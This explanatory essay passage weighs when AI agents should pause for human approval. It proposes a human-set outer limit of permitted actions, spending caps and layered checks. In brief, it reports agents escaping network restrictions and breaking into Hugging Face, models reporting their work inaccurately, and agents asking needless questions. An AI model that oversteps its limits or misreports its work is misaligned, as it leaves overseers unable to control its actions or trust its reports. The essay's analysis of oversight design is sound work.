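| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
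| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Not all of Claude's stops are signs of good judgement. When it lacks a password, for example, it has to stop however confident it is. Claude also seems to miss some of the moments when it should ask, because in the largest group of stops made by humans, people had to volunteer context or corrections that it needed.

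Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the figures. Complex tasks also involve more choices, so more questions on those tasks don't necessarily mean that Claude is more aware of its uncertainty. Judging the stops would require knowing how many were necessary and how many times Claude should have stopped but didn't. In tests where Gulati and colleagues removed information from every task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually asked no questions.

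As people gained experience with Claude, they more often let it run without approving any actions, from about 20% of sessions for new users to over 40% for users with 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Anthropic interprets this, perhaps rightly, as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, but notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

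Anthropic argues from these patterns that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when it runs with less friction, and the study did not compare the harm done under the two kinds of supervision. The study also mostly concerns software, where people can test results before using them. Users who can't easily check an agent's work may be less able to step in at the right time.

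On Anthropic's public interface, human supervision was less common on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### What developers ask of agents in doubt

OpenAI's advice to developers relies more on the type of action than on confidence. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, carry on, and state what it assumed. The model should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes greatly, something blocks it, or the user has to make a decision. It should also check before any irreversible or destructive action. For work that can run by itself,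 OpenAI advises developers to specify which decisions need the user's input. They can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, much like the agents Wang and colleagues modelled.

Anthropic puts more weight on the agent's own doubts. It calls the ability to recognise and act on uncertainty an important safety property, and recommends that other developers train for it too. But it describes this ability as a complement to permission systems and human oversight.

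Both approaches still require the agent to use judgement. Under OpenAI's suggested instructions, the office assistant has to decide whether cancelling a meeting is reversible. It can restore the calendar entry, but it can't recall the notices or undo the plans that people made after reading them. If it decides that the cancellation is reversible, it will pick one of the two meetings, cancel it and mention its assumption afterwards. A developer can prevent this by listing cancellation among the decisions that need the user's input, which replaces the agent's judgement with an external limit where a mistake would be serious.

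### An outer limit that the agent can only narrow

Most of the arguments on both sides are compatible with a mixed design. People set an outer limit on what the agent may do alone, and the agent decides when to ask, abstain or escalate within it. The agent can make the limit narrower in a particular case but never wider. The assistant would then act alone only if two conditions hold:

- the action is on a list that the user or employer has approved
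- its confidence is above 1 − c_l/c_w.

The list determines which actions are allowed and the threshold only addresses uncertainty, so the assistant may not take an action that isn't on the list, even with a confidence of 1. The Friday agents of 2002 ended up with a similar arrangement, in which users could forbid particular actions.

An outer limit caps the harm from confident mistakes, as long as it covers totals as well as single actions. If the assistant may make payments of up to $50, one mistaken payment loses at most $50, but 1,000 of them could lose $50,000. Adding a limit of $500 a day would stop the assistant after ten $50 payments in a day.

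Narrowing the limit does less harm than widening it, but it isn't always safe. If the assistant keeps asking for approval while the user is on a plane, six people may turn up for a meeting that should not take place. So whoever sets the limit must also decide what the assistant should do when nobody answers. Narrowing the limit too often also brings back the stream of requests that people approve without reading.

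Two layers of protection work better together when they miss different harmful actions. Claude Code has an "auto mode", which blocks some risky actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. Willison prefers it to constant approvals but points out that it would still have let the action through in 11% of cases. If an agent's own caution misses 20% of harmful actions and an outer check misses 11%, only 2.2% get past both when the misses are independent. If the agent also misses every action that the outer check misses, 11% get past both, and the agent's caution adds nothing. An outer check that relies on a similar model is more likely to share the agent's mistakes than a fixed rule or a missing permission is.

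Fixed restrictions can fail as well. Digital Trends describes how one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, which led OpenAI to stop the training run. An agent that stays within its scope even when the software would let it leave gives some protection against such gaps. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained a security research model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The researcher sets the limit, and the model's training helps to enforce it. But a new version can be worse at staying in scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, so relying on training alone would be unwise for irreversible actions.

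A written limit also leaves some cases unclear. "Look after my calendar on Friday" surely covers moving a meeting, but perhaps not telling six people why. An agent that resolves such doubts in its own favour widens the limit without noticing. The design therefore needs a rule that if the agent is unsure whether an action is permitted, it treats the action as outside the limit until somebody answers. The agent will ask more questions at first, but each answer can add an entry to the list.

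People also need a way to widen the limit once the agent has proved reliable. The agent can ask for more freedom, but its account of its work is weak evidence, especially given the reporting problems in OpenAI's recent models. Logs and random audits are better evidence, and audits can also reveal changes in conditions that don't affect the agent's confidence. It makes sense to widen the limit one kind of action at a time, for example by letting the assistant cancel small internal meetings before large ones. Many Claude Code users instead switch from approving each action to letting every action run without approval.

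The outer limit should be tight enough that the result would be acceptable even if the agent never asked a question inside it. Suppose the assistant handles 200 small cancellations a month, and its record suggests that at worst 30% would be wrong. If each error is as bad for the user as doing two reviews, the 60 errors are as bad as 120 reviews. That is better than reviewing all 200, so the user can put small cancellations on the list of actions the assistant may take alone. The user should leave them off the list if each error is as bad as 20 reviews, because the errors would then be as bad as 1,200 reviews. This is the ordinary threshold rule, with a pessimistic success rate from the record in place of the agent's confidence.
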